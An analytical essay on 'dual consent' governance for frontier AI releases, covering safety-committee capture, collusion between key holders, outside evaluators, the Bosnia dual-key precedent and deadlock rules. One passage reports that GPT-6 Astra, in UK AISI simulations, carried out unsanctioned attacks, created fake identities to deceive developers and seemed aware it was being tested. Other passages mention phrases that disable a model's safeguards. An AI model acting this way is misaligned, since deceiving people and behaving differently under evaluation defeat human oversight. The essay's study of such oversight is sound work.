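A government might want a model early for its armed forces, or want the company to withhold one from foreign customers. It also has more ways to apply pressure than an investor does, especially if it is a customer, regulator and shareholder at once. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon and has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed the Pentagon contract. A dual consent rule can help here only if supplying a government counts as a release.

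Christiano's government post could create a conflict of interest in either of his roles. In the government, he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he will not be judging OpenAI there. The recusal does not cover his SSC vote when the government wants OpenAI to release something. He could abstain when a release is meant mainly for a government customer.

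A faction might also capture the committee. Since the committee cannot release a model alone, this would mainly lead it to refuse good releases. Those refusals can still hurt people, for instance when a delayed model would have helped hospitals repair their security. Members could be captured if one donor funded the research centres where most of them worked, or if they hoped for jobs at a rival that would gain from a delay. A strong opinion does not make someone captured. Christiano's pessimism about the industry, for example, is his own judgement, and he can change his mind when he sees the evidence.

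### Remedies and what outsiders can look for

Each protection against capture makes something else harder.

| Source of capture | Remedy | Cost | Sign an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Long, staggered terms; no vote for the chief executive on members; removal only for published reasons | A poor member stays longer | Members who refused a release serve out their terms |
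| Information | Evaluators and outside assessors report directly to the committee | Duplicated work, and more people who know secrets | The committee asks for tests that management had not planned |
| Staff and budget | The committee hires its own staff from a budget fixed years ahead | Perhaps $10 million a year | Named staff whom the committee hired |
| Pay and business ties | A flat fee; no members whose firms depend on the company | Fewer candidates who know the industry | A published list of ties and abstentions |
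| Social pressure | Regular meetings without the chief executive | Less trust between the two key holders | Some split votes |
| Investors' hold on the chief executive | No pay tied to launch dates; the committee sees any loan or investment terms that depend on a release | Money may cost more | Launch deadlines in a prospectus or loan agreement |
| A government's hold on either key holder | Officials' requests go to both in writing | Some members need security clearance | A yearly count of requests |
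| A faction's hold on the committee | Several separate bodies nominate members; every refusal states what would change the answer | Slower appointments | Refusals that no test result could change |

A company that can adopt only one of these measures should probably give the committee its own staff, who can find out what management has left out and keep working between meetings. Long terms come next, because independent staff are little use to members who fear losing their seats. Excluding everyone with a business tie to the company is harder to justify, at least for a small committee, because it would also rule out many people who understand the products. The company could instead exclude only people whose firms depend heavily on it, and have members with weaker ties abstain when a release affects their business.

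Refusals are the most obvious sign that a committee is independent, but their absence takes a long time to become informative. In the earlier example, an independent committee refuses about 8 of the 82 proposals that reach it, while a fully captured one refuses none. The independent committee would still have a 36% chance of approving ten in a row. That chance falls below 5% only after about 30 straight approvals, which would take five years at six major releases a year. Because a fully captured committee would refuse nothing, Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is evidence against complete capture.

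Smaller signs of capture appear sooner, and a company could publish them each year. It could report how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it changed or delayed and for how long, how many votes were split, and how many tests the committee's own staff ran. None of these figures would reveal a trade secret. A captured committee could improve them by delaying a few products nobody was in a hurry to launch, so the report should also give management's original release date for each delayed model.

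## When the two key holders collude or share the same interest

Independent staff and long terms protect a safety committee from the chief executive, but they help much less if the members want the launch just as much. If a company releases a dangerous model with both consents, outsiders can't tell from the consents alone why both key holders agreed. The key holders may have struck a corrupt bargain, for example if the chief executive promised the committee's chair a well-paid post in return for a vote. They may each have stood to gain from the launch, so neither needed to offer the other anything. Or they may both have been honest and missed the same flaw.

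| Case | What the key holders know | What an investigator could find | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt bargain | They are breaking their duty | A payment, a promise or a message | Protection for anyone who reports it |
| Shared financial interest | Each may sincerely believe the release is safe | Shareholdings and terms of pay | Committee members with no stake |
| Honest shared mistake | Neither knows about the flaw | A test nobody ran, or a faulty report both relied on | Separate sources of evidence |

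Both key holders can make the same honest mistake, the kind of correlated error that made a second nurse less useful than expected. A shared financial interest is harder to classify. It can amount to tacit collusion, but it may only make both key holders a little too ready to believe a reassuring test result, without any agreement between them.

### What it costs to prevent a bargain

The standard economic model of a corrupt supervisor comes from Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), published as a journal article in 1986. An owner employs an agent to do some work and a supervisor to watch the agent. The agent knows something the owner doesn't, such as how easy the work is, and profits from the owner's ignorance. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the truth and sometimes finds nothing, and can hide proof but not forge it.

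The agent will therefore offer the supervisor a share of the profit to hide any proof. To prevent this, the owner must pay the supervisor at least as much to produce the proof as the agent would pay to hide it. Otherwise the owner pays for supervision and learns little from it.

Under dual consent, the board roughly corresponds to the owner, the chief executive to the agent, and the committee to the supervisor. Suppose a launch would earn the chief executive a $20 million bonus, and disguising a bribe, perhaps as a consulting contract for a committee member's friend, would use up half its value. The committee could then receive at most $10 million for hiding a flaw, so the board would have to offer at least that much for reporting one.

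No board is likely to reward committee members for refusing releases, and none should. In Tirole's model the supervisor cannot invent proof, but a committee member can nearly always find some reason to refuse a release, so the reward would produce unjustified refusals. The board would do better to cut the chief executive's bonus. If the bonus were $2 million, the chief executive could get at most $1 million to the committee. Making secret payments harder to disguise would reduce that amount further.

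### Splitting the evidence between supervisors

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that an owner can also make bribes smaller by dividing supervision among regulators. In their model, all the regulators are willing to take bribes, but each can observe only part of the information about a firm.

Suppose a chief executive would pay $10 million to hide a cybersecurity flaw if nothing else would delay the launch, but only $1 million if a separate reviewer had found a biological risk that would probably delay it anyway. A reviewer who saw both sets of results would know when to ask for $10 million. A reviewer who saw only the cybersecurity results wouldn't know, and could ask for no more than $1 million to be sure the chief executive would accept. The company could then deter the bribe with a much smaller reward.

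The result depends on reviewers making these safe offers. A reviewer might instead ask for $10 million and risk a refusal, and the advantage could then disappear.

An AI developer could have separate teams test for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, with each team reporting directly to the committee. OpenAI divides this work by subject, but this adds little protection against a bargain because the subject leaders all report to Jain. With separate teams, nobody may see how two modest risks combine, so the committee's own staff would have to put the findings together.

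### Bribery when two people must agree

People do not always behave as these models assume. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested joint approval of bribes with 192 participants in Munich. A participant playing a firm could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who kept the money could then do the firm a favour, which cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16, and cost other participants or a medical charity 24. The same people played together for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned corruption.

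Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. The members of a pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If the disagreement remained after that, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block the favour.

Officials acting alone went through with 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs went through with 47% when each official received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had each agreed 25% of the time, independently of each other, pairs would have gone through with about 6%.

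The pairs seem to have talked themselves into the deal. When each official received the full bribe, both favoured the deal from the start in 24% of pairs, close to the rate for officials deciding alone. In another 23%, they disagreed at first and the official in favour won, even though the other could have blocked the deal by continuing to refuse. Only about 12% of the statements in their messages mentioned the harm to others.

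Pairs were also clearly more willing than single officials to do the favour for a large bribe, but not for a small one. A committee that behaved the same way would refuse some minor launches and approve the most lucrative ones, so counting its refusals would make it look more independent than it was.

Joint approval has worked better in other experiments. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch required two bribers to agree, without communicating, before they could pay a bribe. The requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes over repeated rounds. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, suspected that communication explained why this result differed from Schikora's. In Horten's experiment, with 177 participants at the University of Passau, a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for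 30 seconds before deciding.

Individual officials accepted about half the bribes with or without the chat. But both members of a pair accepted the bribe 25% of the time when they could not talk, as expected if they decided independently, and 41% of the time when they could. The higher rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 in the earlier formula for two key holders. This was a student seminar paper whose participants played for snacks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the result suggests that conversation can make two consents less independent without making either person more corrupt.

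### Joint dishonesty without a conversation

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied pairs who could communicate only through the numbers they reported. One person rolled a die in private and reported the result. The partner saw the report, then did the same. If the two reported numbers matched, each person received that number in euros. Otherwise neither received anything. Each pair did this 20 times.

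The experiment, run in Germany, included 280 people in pairs and 36 who played both parts alone. The 20 pairs in the main version reported matching numbers 81.5% of the time, whereas honest pairs would have done so 16.7% of the time. Half of the second players reported a match in all 20 rounds, which would almost never happen honestly. People playing alone reported matches 55% of the time, so they also lied, but much less.

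Some players suggested a lie without words. In one pair, both players reported a 4 in each of the first five rounds. In the sixth, the first player reported another 4 but the second reported a 6, giving up that round's pay, apparently to propose a more profitable number. A chief executive and a committee could reach a similar understanding through a series of votes, leaving no message for an investigator to find.

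When the researchers also tried paying the second player a fixed €1 whatever the result, matches fell to about 42%. Fixing the first player's pay instead had much the same effect. A repeat in Britain again found less lying with fixed pay, and doubling the stakes made no difference. Removing one key holder's financial interest may therefore be enough to reduce collusion, although 42% is still far above the honest rate. Some people will apparently lie to benefit a partner even when they gain nothing themselves.

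### From students to directors

Company directors differ from the typical participant in experiments on joint dishonesty, who is young, anonymous and playing for modest sums. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 10,923 people and found less joint dishonesty among older participants, in field studies, and when the lies harmed someone outside the group. These findings suggest that directors judging a dangerous model would be more honest than students rolling dice. Directors also sign their names, and shareholders can sue them, whereas none of the experiments in the review penalised lying.

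However, people lied more when the financial incentives were high, as a task went on, and when their partners lied. Directors may have millions of dollars at stake and work together for years. Leib and colleagues also cite the Volkswagen engineers who worked together to manipulate emissions tests. One estimate put the damage from the cars in the United States at 59 early deaths and $450 million.

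A director's decision is also less clear-cut than reporting a 6 after rolling a 2. A director can't be certain whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and so can lean towards consent without lying. The percentages from these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a real committee would collude. The effect of fixed pay is a better guide, because it comes from comparing similar people who differed only in what they stood to gain.

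### A member with $10 million of shares

Suppose a committee member owns $10 million of the company's shares and a release would raise the price by 1%. The member would gain $100,000 by consenting, even if the chief executive offers nothing and doesn't know about the shares.

The shares also give the member a reason to be careful, because a disaster would lower the price. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, a successful launch would add $10 billion to its value, and a disaster would reduce its value by 20%, or $200 billion. The member's shares are then a reason to consent only if the chance of disaster is below about 5%. But the share price leaves out most of the harm to other people. If the disaster would also do $1 trillion of damage outside the company, the total cost would be $1.2 trillion. Leaving aside the benefit to customers, the launch would then be worthwhile only if the chance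 of disaster is below about 0.8%.

If the chance is between 0.8% and 5%, the member can serve the shareholders faithfully and still consent to a release that does more harm than good. A chief executive with shares would consent for the same reason.

The $100,000 figure overstates the temptation in some cases, because a refusal often only delays the gain while engineers fix the model. The figure is more accurate when a rival is about to launch and the delay would lose customers permanently.

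Shared interests can be social too. In experiments by Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022), participants could cheat for money when reporting their own performance, and a leader chose whether to check. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. A committee that asks few questions may get on well with management, and both sides may sincerely call this trust.

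### What a company can do

Limits on shareholding are the simplest remedy. Committee members should receive a flat fee and own no shares in the company, directly or through a family trust. A blind trust would not help if it still held the company's shares. The ban should continue for a couple of years after a member leaves, because otherwise the chief executive could promise the member shares on departure. A company that already pays its directors in shares could buy back those shares before the directors join the committee.

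Rotation makes it harder for the key holders to sustain a long-running understanding. It conflicts with the long terms that protect members from capture, but a company can have both if members serve one long, non-renewable term and different staff check each release. Members could draw lots to decide who leads each review. Like compulsory leave at a bank, this would let someone else examine work that one person might otherwise handle for years.

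Published reasons can help in all three cases. Key holders who have made a bargain would have to write down a false justification that others could test, and outsiders may notice a risk that two honest key holders overlooked. The reasons should include an estimate of the harm to people outside the company. Leib recommends drawing attention to such harm because groups are more honest when they believe their lies hurt someone.

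The record should also show when a member changes a provisional no to a yes, and why. The officials in Schikora's study first chose separately, as members would under a good dual consent rule, but those who objected usually gave in afterwards, and nobody outside the pair asked them why. The company could let an outside auditor see every such change and publish a yearly count without naming members.

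Leib also suggests forgiving people who took part in wrongdoing if they come forward. On a safety committee, the first person to report a bargain could keep their fee and the company's help with legal costs. Each party would then know that the other could gain by confessing, so neither could rely on the other to keep the secret. This remedy is almost useless against a shared financial interest, because the members have no bargain to confess.

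### What an outside audit can find

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. An auditor could check committee members' shareholdings against the rules, look for unexplained payments, and verify that each consent came before its release. If a company included dual consent in its published framework, an auditor testing compliance with that framework would have to examine the consents.

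An annual audit may still miss a bad decision. The federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June includes annual audits. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that these would test whether a developer had followed its own framework, but not whether its public reports were complete or its redactions justified. A company could pass even if both key holders had properly signed off on releasing a dangerous model. The audit could also come most of a year after the release.

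An auditor chosen and paid by the company may be lenient to keep its business, much as a committee member may be lenient to get another term. The committee shouldn't choose the auditor either, since the auditor will be examining the committee. A regulator could assign an auditor from an approved list, with the company paying a fixed fee.

### A third key outside the company

A stronger remedy is to require a third consent from a body that gains nothing from the release. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, 20 of them bad, two key holders who had agreed to approve everything would release all 20 bad ones. Adding an independent outsider as accurate as the original key holders would cut that to 6, but would also block 4 good releases. If the two insiders were already honest and independent, the outsider would reduce bad releases only from 1.8 to about 0.5 and increase the number of good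 releases refused from 7.8 to 11.4. The third key is worth much more to someone who distrusts both insiders. The outsider's consent must be required for every release, because under a 2-of-3 rule the two insiders could approve one without it.

An outside key would partly answer Jackson's objection that a private company should not make these decisions alone. A company that refuses a release can lose business to a rival, which hurts both of its key holders. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also cites tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published 25 days after the model's release. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed aware that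 it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but a third key holder would still have wanted to see it before the launch.

The United States government reviewed Astra before its release, but the release did not require the government's consent. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not come back with anything the company needed to change. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) commented that "no approval was withheld because none was on offer". The European Commission's new powers to evaluate models apply only once a model is on the market.

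OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different powers for a government evaluator. OpenAI's proposal would make a federal evaluation compulsory, but the evaluator's role would be closer to advisory, since it could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would give the government a veto by letting it block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

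### Delay, politics and capacity

Giving a government the third key raises serious objections. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, supports compulsory review but concedes that developers release models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. A government review need not add years, or even weeks, if it runs alongside the company's own. The model clause already allows 30 business days for testing and for the committee to read the file, which is longer than the 30-day government window.

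Politics is a harder problem, because officials with a third key could use it to punish a company they disliked or approve a friend's model too easily. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had found Fable more dangerous than other models. Another company had discovered a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but received no such order. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

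But the government could stop Fable without holding a key. A law requiring published evidence, equal treatment and a deadline would probably leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. Sexton also considers licensed private verifiers, which would be more independent of the White House. But developers would pay them, so they could end up approving models without real scrutiny. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a model could be released without anyone's approval, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would report it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model.

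The immediate obstacle is capacity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's evaluator, has a budget of $15 million. If five developers each made six major releases a year, CAISI could spend at most $500,000 on each. Sexton wants a budget of at least $100 million, which would raise that to about $3.3 million. Money would not solve everything, since Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves. But she thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

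If the third key holder is an underfunded agency, it is especially important to decide what happens when the agency doesn't respond. Blocking the release until it does could let a staff shortage in Washington delay every new model, but treating silence as consent would give developers a reason to hope the agency stays understaffed. A reasonable compromise would require the agency's consent only for models above a high danger threshold. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could give the model to a small group of vetted customers, but would still need explicit approval to release it generally or publish the weights.

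A developer could give a nonprofit evaluator the third key to its most dangerous models by contract, without waiting for Congress. The evaluator could not accept shares in the company or funding that depended on whether it consented to a release. It might well hesitate to take on the legal risk, so the company would have to cover it. Anyone with a post at both organizations would have to recuse themselves from the decision.

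## When the chief executive and the committee disagree

A committee that is hard to capture and gains nothing from a launch will sometimes refuse a release that the chief executive wants. The model clause then blocks the release until both agree, which is usually the safer result. But blocking an action can do great harm, as it did when the United Nations and NATO shared control of air strikes in Bosnia.

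### The dual key in Bosnia

During the Bosnian war, the UN had lightly armed peacekeepers on the ground and NATO had aircraft overhead. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) describes the "dual key" arrangement that NATO approved on August 9, 1993. The UN Secretary-General had to authorise the first use of air power. Each air strike also needed the agreement of the UN's Force Commander and the commander of NATO's southern forces.

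NATO hoped that the threat of strikes would make the Bosnian Serb army lift its siege of Sarajevo. The UN worried more that the Serbs would retaliate against its peacekeepers. The threat worked in February 1994, when both organisations backed an ultimatum and the Serbs moved many of their heavy weapons away from the city. David Hannay, then Britain's ambassador to the UN, later said that this success hid the weaknesses of the dual key, because the commanders never had to use it (*International Decision Making in the Age of Genocide*, conference transcript, 2015). When UN troops first requested air support, in March 1994, approval took so long that no aircraft came.

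Either NATO or the UN could refuse to approve an air attack. In April 1994, after a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft, NATO's commander stopped approving attacks on small battlefield targets. In May 1995, NATO bombed Serb ammunition bunkers, and the Serbs took hostage or trapped more than 400 UN personnel. The UN's Special Representative, Yasushi Akashi, then told the UN commander in Bosnia to put the safety of UN personnel ahead of the mission for the time being.

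### The requests from Srebrenica

Srebrenica was a besieged town in eastern Bosnia that the UN had declared a "safe area". The Dutch battalion's requests for air support there had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo before they reached the Force Commander in Zagreb. The UN report reconstructs what happened to the requests in July 1995.

- **July 6.** Serb tanks fired on a UN observation post, and the Dutch commander asked for air support. Tuzla approved the request. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it because he thought the situation did not yet meet the Force Commander's strict criteria.
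- **July 8.** The Dutch commander apparently asked again and got the same answer. The Serbs captured the post.
- **July 9.** An aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no requests, which was true only because Sarajevo had stopped them. The UN warned the Serbs that aircraft would respond if they attacked a new Dutch position south of the town.
- **July 10.** Serb infantry advanced in the evening, and this time a request reached Zagreb. The Force Commander decided against using aircraft in the dark.
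- **July 11.** The Dutch troops waited in their bunkers for air strikes they expected at about 7 a.m., while their headquarters waited to hear that the Serbs had attacked again. A new request may have lost half an hour because it was incomplete, on the wrong form, or held up by a broken fax line. The NATO aircraft, in the air since 6 a.m., had to go back to Italy to refuel. Akashi approved the request at 12:17 p.m. Two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 2:40 p.m., when Serb troops were already in the town. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages, the Dutch defence minister asked for the attacks to stop, and the UN agreed.

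Serb forces then murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys.

NATO refused none of these requests, while the UN's own chain of command turned down at least three and perhaps five, so removing NATO's key would have changed nothing. Removing the UN's key might have helped, because NATO could then have attacked without waiting, but the hostages might have been killed as a result. The UN's leaders were reluctant to use air power at all because they feared it would draw the UN into the war, get out of their control, disrupt aid deliveries, and lead to reprisals.

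Earlier air strikes might have saved Srebrenica. Serb documents suggest that the attackers at first had limited aims and decided to take all of Srebrenica only after they advanced more easily than expected. David Harland, who wrote the UN report, saw at least "a prima facie case" that the failure to use air power contributed "very largely" to the town's fall, according to RFE/RL.

Participants in the 2015 conference agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response. But the conference summary, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2015), also lists an unclear mandate, poor intelligence and the lack of an agreed strategy. The dual key was probably less to blame than the UN's reluctance, though it allowed a reluctant UN to veto action.

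A company can repeat the mistake made in Sarajevo if staff turn down requests that the key holders never see. An engineer might ask for an urgent fix and hear from a manager that the committee would never approve it. The company should log each request when someone makes it, and only a key holder should be able to refuse it.

### How the UN key moved to a commander

After Srebrenica fell, NATO agreed to bomb in more circumstances, and the Secretary-General delegated the UN's key to the Force Commander. According to *Operation Deliberate Force*, NATO and the UN agreed in principle on a plan and targets on August 14. This let the commanders settle much of their disagreement before they had to act.

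On August 28, a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. The Force Commander was away, so the key had passed to Rupert Smith, the British general commanding the UN troops in Bosnia. An exposed group of UN troops left Serb-held territory that evening. Smith turned the key at about 8 p.m., without consulting his UN superiors or the governments that supplied the troops. The UN Secretariat in New York learned of it six hours later. Bombing began early on August 30, and within days the siege of Sarajevo had in effect ended.

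Jenonne Walker, a White House official at the time, said at the conference that the dual key worked better once commanders on the ground held the UN's half. That is plausible, but by then governments were also more willing to use force, fewer peacekeepers were exposed to capture, and the UN had its own heavy guns near Sarajevo.

Delegation also ended the deadlock by giving the UN's key to someone who wanted to act. This helped in Bosnia, where refusing had been the worse mistake. A company that gave the safety committee's key to an executive close to the launch would get faster decisions, but it would lose the independent judgement that the second key was meant to provide.

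### Why disputed releases are risky

In the earlier example of 100 proposals, the chief executive and the committee each independently approve 30% of the bad releases and 95% of the good ones. On average, the chief executive approves 8 proposals that the committee rejects, of which 4.2 are bad and 3.8 are good. A disputed release is therefore bad about 53% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a release that both approve.

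| What happens to a disputed release | Bad releases made | Good releases refused |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases it | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| The company holds it back | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| An independent assessor decides | 3.1 | 4.2 |

If a deadlock ends in release, the company makes the same 6 bad releases as it would if the chief executive decided alone. Requiring the committee's consent then achieves nothing, except perhaps a delay in which someone might find the flaw.

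The assessor in the last row is as accurate as the key holders, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It would let through about 1.3 of the disputed bad releases and 3.6 of the disputed good ones. Giving the assessor a casting vote is better than holding back every disputed release only if a bad release does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as a false refusal. That may be true of a modest product update, but it is very unlikely to be true of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

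### Ways out of a deadlock

| Way out | Whom it favours | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| No release until both agree | The committee | Members hold out for something unrelated, or the chief executive resubmits the model until they tire |
| Time limit, then release | The chief executive | Management supplies evidence slowly and waits |
| Time limit, then refusal | The committee | Members let the time run out without giving reasons |
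| Limited release | The chief executive | The company keeps adding users until the release is general |
| Outside assessor decides | Whoever chooses the assessor | That party picks someone whose views it already knows |
| Full board decides | Usually the chief executive | The chief executive turns the vote into a test of confidence |
| Replacement of a key holder | Whoever controls appointments | The new key holder has promised a particular answer |

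Holding a model back until both agree works only if the company limits resubmissions. If the chief executive could submit the same model three times and the committee judged it afresh each time, a bad release would have a 66% chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7³), and the company would make 3.9 bad releases instead of 1.8. Real committee members would remember their earlier answer, but they would also face more pressure each time. Management should therefore have to present new evidence or a changed model before asking again.

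Time limits are useful for getting an answer, as long as the release stays blocked when time runs out. A committee that refuses a release might have five business days to explain what evidence would change its mind. If the members cannot name any, the board has good reason to ask whether they object to this model or to releases in general.

A limited release can settle some disputes by producing evidence. If the key holders disagree about how often a model makes serious errors in ordinary work, a month of use by 200 vetted customers may be enough to find out. The same trial would reveal much less about deliberate misuse, because few vetted customers are attackers. Both key holders should have to approve the limited release, including the number of users and the end date. Otherwise the chief executive could respond to every refusal with a smaller launch. A limited release doesn't work for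 published weights, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

An outside assessor is most useful when the dispute is about a fact, such as whether a safeguard blocks 95% of attacks. The key holders should choose the assessor before any dispute starts and agree on the question in writing. For a dangerous model, the assessor should only advise, because an assessor with a casting vote could side with the chief executive and overrule the committee, as under a 2-of-3 rule.

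Directors appointed the chief executive and follow the company's finances, so the full board will usually favour a launch on appeal. The chief executive can also threaten to resign, and the November 2023 dispute at OpenAI showed how much a board can lose when it breaks with its chief executive. The board could still help by paying for more tests or making both sides explain themselves. But it should not be able to overturn the committee's refusal, because the committee would then be only advisory whenever the chief executive chose to appeal.

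Boards need a way to remove a committee member who refuses everything, or a chief executive who would launch anything. But a board could also use that power in the middle of a dispute to appoint someone who will consent to the release. To discourage this, a rule could let a new chief executive or committee member refuse the release at once but make them wait 90 days before consenting to it. The board would then gain little from such an appointment.

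A tenth paragraph of the model clause could cover most of this:

10. If either key holder refuses a covered act, each must state in writing within [5] business days what evidence would change their answer. Either may ask for a written opinion from an outside assessor whom both chose before the dispute. Management may resubmit the act only with new evidence or a changed model. Anyone who becomes a key holder during the dispute may not consent to the act for [90] days.

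### When refusing is dangerous

Deadlock is much less dangerous for a developer that runs a model on its own computers than it was for the UN at Srebrenica. The UN could not pause the Serb advance while it considered a request, but the developer can usually pause the danger because either the chief executive or the committee may halt the model or one of its functions. A few cases remain hard.

Suppose attackers discover a phrase that switches off a released model's safeguards. If a filter can block the phrase, engineers can install it immediately, because the model clause does not require consent for a new restriction. But the only lasting repair may be a retrained model with new capabilities, which needs both consents. A full review would take at least 30 business days, and attackers could exploit the weakness during that time.

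The company should normally turn off the vulnerable function until the key holders have decided. If hospitals or security teams depend on it, the committee's chair could give a seven-day consent on the committee's behalf after a short set of tests, but the chief executive would still have to consent. If the chair refuses, the function stays off. A chief executive might try to slip a new feature into the security fix, so the committee's staff should compare the repaired model with the last approved version and reject any change that the repair doesn't need.

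The chief executive may refuse a fix, perhaps because it would make the product slower or less popular. Under dual consent, the committee cannot force a release, but it can block the unsafe version. A chief executive who has to choose between a slower product and no product will probably approve the fix.

Published weights are the exception, because the company cannot switch off other people's copies. A repaired version may be the only help it can offer, and some users will never install it. An urgent procedure is more useful here, but adding new capabilities is also riskier, because the company cannot recall the repaired version either.

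Refusing a new model can be the riskier choice when it would replace a less safe one. Suppose the current model has a 3% chance of causing a serious incident over the next year, and the proposed one has a 1% chance. If the committee refuses the new model because 1% is too high, customers keep using the one with a 3% chance. But if the company releases the new model and keeps the old one available, the combined chance could be nearly 4%. The release therefore reduces the risk only if the company withdraws the old model, and consent should be conditional on that.

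Comparing the two models may also be difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, resisted misuse better than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. A committee that refuses a replacement should have to record whether it would also halt the current model, and why. Keeping the old model in use can be reasonable, because the company may have learned more about its faults from a year of use than it could learn about the new model's faults from any test. But the members should make that choice deliberately, since a refusal keeps the old model in use whether or not they have considered its risks.

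### The argument that rivals will release anyway

A chief executive may tell the committee that refusing a release would be pointless because a rival is about to release something equally dangerous. Even if the rival probably will, refusing can prevent a good deal of harm. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of launching in three months and otherwise won't launch that year, and that the monthly harm is the same whether one model is out or both. Over a year, refusing avoids all the harm in the first three months and, on average, a fifth of the harm in the other nine, or 4.8 months' worth out of 12 (40%). It would prevent more if two dangerous models did more harm than one.

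The argument is stronger when the rival's model is already public and has weaker safeguards. Suppose each user of the rival's model causes twice as much harm, on average, as each user of the proposed one. Each customer who switches then reduces total harm by as much as each person new to this kind of model adds. So even though the proposed model is safer, releasing it would reduce total harm only if more than half of its users came from the rival.

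A committee can check some of this. Its staff can run the same tests on the rival's public model and ask for evidence about where the new users would come from. It should give very little weight to rumours about launch dates, which management can hardly verify and has a strong motive to believe.

The chief executive may still be right that refusing a release will lose customers, as some of OpenAI's users threatened to leave when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee should count lost customers as a cost of refusing, but the loss doesn't affect whether the model is safe.
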